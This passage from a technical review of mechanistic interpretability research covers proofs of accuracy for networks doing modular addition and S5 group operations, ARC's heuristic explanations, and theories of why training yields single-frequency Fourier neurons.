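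An empty guarantee is much harder to interpret, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and a poor translation can fail even if the explanation is right. For example, Wu and colleagues adapted their accuracy proofs to give an upper limit on cross-entropy loss but got no meaningful limits. The same explanation had guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for many of the networks, so the proof technique seems to be at fault.

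This also makes the coset account's score of 0% weaker evidence than it looks. Its verifier averages each neuron's weights over cosets and assumes the worst about whatever the account leaves open. The resulting idealized networks had positive margins, but the bound on their difference from the real networks was larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They removed one obvious handicap by training networks without the output bias, which the coset account doesn't mention, but the verifier still couldn't guarantee any accuracy. The result shows that the coset account is incomplete, and the ρ-set account supplies much of what it lacks.

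These proofs are useful mainly for grading explanations. Their guarantees have little practical use for networks this small. If a network answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99%, with a fraction of the computation a proof needs. A proof also rules out rare failures that sampling could miss, but so does testing all 14,400 pairs, which takes two seconds.

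### Larger networks and looser standards

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and falsifiability. They conclude that compact proofs are promising because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. (Jaburi also worked on the ρ-set paper.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

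One obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for every task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's activations at many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof treats the features as acting separately, then puts an upper limit on the error from their interactions. For a small language model that writes children's stories, this limit was useful within single MLP layers but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole network.

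The error terms were also useful for training. A crosscoder trained to keep interactions small retained about 60% of an MLP layer's performance using only the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder.

Other researchers have proved more limited results, which apply only near particular inputs, whereas the guarantees for S5 cover all inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. To interpret a language model, researchers replace parts of it with simpler networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far these replacements can deviate from the original when words in a sentence change to synonyms. In GPT-2, an early language model, the gap grew in later layers. Special training cut the proven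 limit by about 90% at one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after such changes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proof is the right standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a network, and that proving something has no structure is often very hard. ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that the unexplained parts behave randomly until someone points out a pattern. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but without any guarantee.

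That trade seems reasonable for large networks, where the worst case may be far from anything that happens. But it gives up the protection against rare failures, and a heuristic estimate could be right because two mistakes cancel. To grade such explanations, ARC counts the bits of coincidence an explanation contains and the bits it leaves unexplained. In one example, a logic circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, which is 256 bits of surprise without an explanation. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces the total to 23 bits.

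Even this looser standard is hard to meet. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out what several of its neurons do, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy competitively with random sampling. The S5 networks have more than 46,000 weights even after merging the matrices before the ReLU. Their size was less of an obstacle because the task's symmetry made it enough to check one question instead of 14,400.

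## What theories of training predict

A proof that a finished network adds correctly does not explain why training produced that network rather than an equally accurate alternative, such as a lookup table or a network whose weights show no sparse Fourier pattern. Theorists have tried to derive three observed facts from the training process: each neuron uses one frequency, its input and output phases match, and a network uses several frequencies.

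### The solution with the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave the first result of this kind. They asked which network is best, without following training step by step. Their network has one hidden layer, squared activations, no biases and separate weights for a and b. It trains on all P² pairs, so there is no test set. (Fourier features still emerge in that case, as the Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* shows for P = 71.)

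A network's margin is the smallest gap, on any question, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, with the total size of the weights held fixed. By an earlier theorem, as the penalty on large weights shrinks toward zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible value.

The proof first compares the right answer with the average wrong answer instead of the best one. A neuron's contribution to this lead, averaged over all questions, is proportional to

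Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of its weights for a, b and the answers, and j runs over the non-zero frequencies. Each frequency adds a product of three sizes, but the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies, each size falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of what one frequency would give, so a neuron does best with a single frequency. The coefficients are complex numbers, and their product counts most when

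output phase = phase for a + phase for b.

Morwani and colleagues proved that, for an odd prime P and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron, uses every frequency at least once and obeys the phase rule in Gromov's construction.

The last part of the prediction, that the network uses every frequency, does not fit the main network, which uses only five of 56. The network has 512 neurons and the theorem requires 448, so width does not explain the mismatch. When the margin is largest, all wrong answers get the same logit, so the logits are those of a lookup table and contain every frequency at equal amplitude. The ablations ruled this out for the main network.

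The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay sums squares. Cubes suit squared activations because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. In networks trained with this penalty, almost every neuron had exactly one frequency, and all frequencies appeared. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, which are more common, the strongest frequency held about 90% of a typical neuron's Fourier power, so the prediction was close but not exact.

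Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. Each extra number quadruples the network width the theorem requires. They trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, and again found that each neuron used a single frequency and that the neurons together used every frequency.

For groups whose irreps are real, the same argument gives one irrep per neuron. If the characters also meet a further condition, as they do for S5, a wide enough network uses all the non-trivial irreps. For S5 that takes 1,190 neurons, about nine times as many as in the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied, which mostly learned two irreps.

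### Competition between frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He and colleagues followed the weights over time to study whether training reaches the best solution. Their theory covers a network with squared activations that adds the two inputs' embeddings and trains on all input pairs, starting from very small random weights. While its outputs stay small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and lowering the loss amounts to raising the average lead that Morwani and colleagues studied. Neurons don't affect each other in this phase, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron.

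For one frequency in one neuron, let α and φ be the size and phase of the wave in the input weights, and β and ψ those of the wave in the output weights. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. Then, approximately,

dα/dt = 2P αβ cos D,

dβ/dt = P α² cos D,

dD/dt = −P (4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The third equation drives D toward zero, so the output phase ends up at twice the input phase, as Yip and colleagues measured in transformers with constant attention. This relation sets in early. The equations keep α²β sin D constant, so if α and β start equal and D starts at 90°, D falls to about 6° by the time the output wave reaches 1.8 times its original size.

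The first two equations make large waves grow faster than small ones. If two aligned frequencies in the same neuron both have α = √2 β (the ratio that the equations approach) and one starts 10% larger, the smaller one grows only tenfold in the time the larger one grows a hundredfold. The larger one is then 11 times the size of the smaller. A frequency that starts with D above 90° shrinks at first. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates the neuron.

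They proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. Their later paper on groups proves that if the phases are aligned, the one that starts largest dominates. When size and phase both vary, the evidence comes from simulations, in which the dominant frequency typically started out both fairly large and well aligned.

The finished networks match the theory. With P = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron had one dominant frequency, the output phases were double the input phases, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Squared activations trained badly in practice because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest. ReLU worked better, but a neuron that started with a single frequency also picked up small waves at three and five times that frequency in its input weights. The early dynamics don't produce the wave at *twice* the main frequency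 that Yip and colleagues found in most neurons, so it presumably develops later, once the neurons begin to affect each other.

### One irrep per neuron in any finite group

Four months later, He and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite group. The network again has squared activations and trains on the complete table, but it now has separate weights for the two inputs, because the order of the inputs matters in some groups. Training first changes the directions of each neuron's weights while keeping the neuron's overall strength small and fixed, then freezes the directions and lets the strength grow.

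The main theorem covers the first stage and uses an approximation of the loss for small outputs. From random starting weights, every neuron converges with probability one to a single non-trivial irrep, along with the irrep's complex conjugate if the two differ. The proof shows that training increases a sum of triple products, one per irrep. This sum is the matrix version of the formula of Morwani and colleagues. A neuron that mixes irreps can also be in equilibrium, but that equilibrium is unstable, and random starting weights almost never lead to it.

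The theorem also restricts how a neuron uses its irrep. In the standard irrep of S5, a neuron's input weights could be any mixture of the 16 entries of ρ(x), but the theorem allows only the form v · ρ(x)r, for two fixed vectors v and r. Wu and colleagues had found this form in trained ReLU networks. In their ρ-set account, v is one of a few special vectors and the neurons share r. The theorem allows v and r to point in any direction and treats each neuron separately, so it predicts irreps but not cosets. For modular addition, the alignment between the layers reduces to the phase rule.

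The theory is less accurate about which irreps a network learns. An irrep with d × d matrices accounts for d² of the basis functions on the group, so random initial weights favor large irreps. In S5, the 6 × 6 irrep starts with 30% of the weights' squared norm on average, and the sign irrep with under 1%. More neurons did learn large irreps in He and colleagues' own experiments. But the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues consistently learned the sign irrep first and never learned the 6 × 6 one.

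For commutative groups, He and colleagues also proved that the frequencies and phases spread out evenly over the neurons, and that a wide enough network then answers correctly. The proof excludes groups with a non-trivial irrep that equals its own conjugate, such as addition modulo an even number. For other groups, they showed correct answers only by experiment, on a group with 21 elements. They leave grokking open, since a network trained on the whole table has no unseen examples to generalize to.

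### A basis derived from the training data

Both of these analyses write the weights as waves. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes the basis a theory should explain, so they start from the training data instead. While the weights are small, the gradient depends on a few statistics, which they call probability signatures. For each value of a, these are the frequencies of each b, each answer, and each combination of b and answer.

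In the complete addition table, the first two statistics are uniform, because knowing that a is 7 tells us nothing about b or about a + b. Their terms cancel, leaving only the third statistic. For a = 7, this is a table with nonzero entries only where the answer is b + 7, and multiplying a list by it shifts the list by 7 places.

The P possible shifts govern early training. Because shifts give the same result in any order, they share a set of patterns that each shift only multiplies by a constant. If shifting such a pattern by one place multiplies it by ω, shifting it by P places multiplies it by ω^P. Shifting by P places also returns the pattern to where it began, so ω^P = 1. The patterns that satisfy this are the complex waves of the Fourier transform, which therefore follow from the shifts and don't have to be assumed.

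In these coordinates the frequencies separate. With u, v and w for a neuron's coefficients at one frequency,

du/dt = C w v̄ − λu,

and similarly for v and w. Here v̄ is the complex conjugate of v, C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The competition and the phase rule follow as before, but weight decay now adds a threshold. Without it, each frequency would grow without limit in a finite time under these equations. If none of a neuron's frequencies would get there soon enough, the whole neuron shrinks toward zero.

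Wang and colleagues saw this filtering in networks with 2,000 neurons and P = 113. Most neurons shrank, and those that grew were concentrated on a few frequencies. One in ten training labels was random. Without weight decay, the networks memorized these random labels and failed on the test pairs. Moderate weight decay let them generalize without fitting the random labels, but too much prevented them from learning anything.

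A smaller experiment tested whether the approximate equations predict which frequency becomes dominant in each neuron. With P = 7 and 50 neurons, the researchers ran the equations and a real network from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right a third of the time. This result directly supports the competition account, though it is based on about 25 neurons.

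### Whether the Fourier basis is natural

This derivation bears on an older argument about whether the Fourier basis is natural for modular addition or only seems so because we know what the networks learned. The case that it is natural rests on convolution, the operation that turns the one-hot vectors for a and b into the one-hot vector for a + b. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one in which every convolution becomes ordinary multiplication.

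One objection is that this explanation is easy to give afterwards and that predicting the algorithm would have been more impressive, although at least one researcher did arrive at it independently. A better objection is that ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is also a convolution, yet a network trained on sums that never wrap round might learn the size of each number instead. The analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that wrapping matters because, without it, a large input makes a large sum more likely, so the terms that cancel in modular addition would remain and dominate early training.

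Mallinar and Beaglehole, in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2025), studied a learning method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. When trained on modular arithmetic, it also learned features made of shifted copies of one pattern, and the paper presents theoretical evidence that the method uses these features to carry out the Fourier algorithm.

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. The statistics predicted the Hadamard basis, whose patterns consist only of +1 and −1, and the trained weights developed it. This success doesn't favor their method over the representation account, because XOR on six binary digits is a group and the Hadamard patterns are its irreps. An operation that doesn't form a group would be a harder test.

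The Fourier solution is not inevitable, however. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that fits every input pair without sparse Fourier weights, though with a smaller margin. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives cases in which a neuron trained alone doesn't settle on one frequency. This also happens under several variants of training. The theorem for groups gives a single irrep with probability one, so if both results are right, these cases must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

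### All frequencies or only a few

The theories explain why a network has more than one frequency, but they predict too many. If each of 512 neurons were randomly assigned one of 56 frequencies, the chance of at least one frequency going unused would be about 0.5%, but the main network leaves 51 unused.

Efficiency doesn't explain the small number of frequencies. He et al. built networks for addition modulo 23, each with 128 neurons of fixed strength, and varied the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11.

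The type of loss may affect how many frequencies a network learns. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyzes a network that multiplies its inputs directly and trains on squared error. The network learns complex waves greedily, and each one removes 1/P of the initial error. Five ordinary frequencies correspond to ten complex waves, so with P = 113 they would remove only 9% of the squared error, although they are enough to answer every question correctly. Cross-entropy can be close to zero at that point, so learning more frequencies would reduce it only slightly. But He and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, and their networks still used every frequency.

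The shared embedding seems a likelier cause, since McCracken and colleagues' one-layer MLPs used nearly all the frequencies without a trainable embedding and only a handful with one. In the main transformer, all 512 neurons depend on the same 128 embedding values per number, so they can share the weight-decay penalty for representing a frequency. The theorems don't cover this case because their networks have no such embedding.

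The theorems also do not cover trained attention, and most of them assume plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Even for the networks they do cover, they describe what happens over random starting weights. They could not have predicted that the transformer Nanda and colleagues trained would use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or whether its attention heads or its neurons would do the multiplying.
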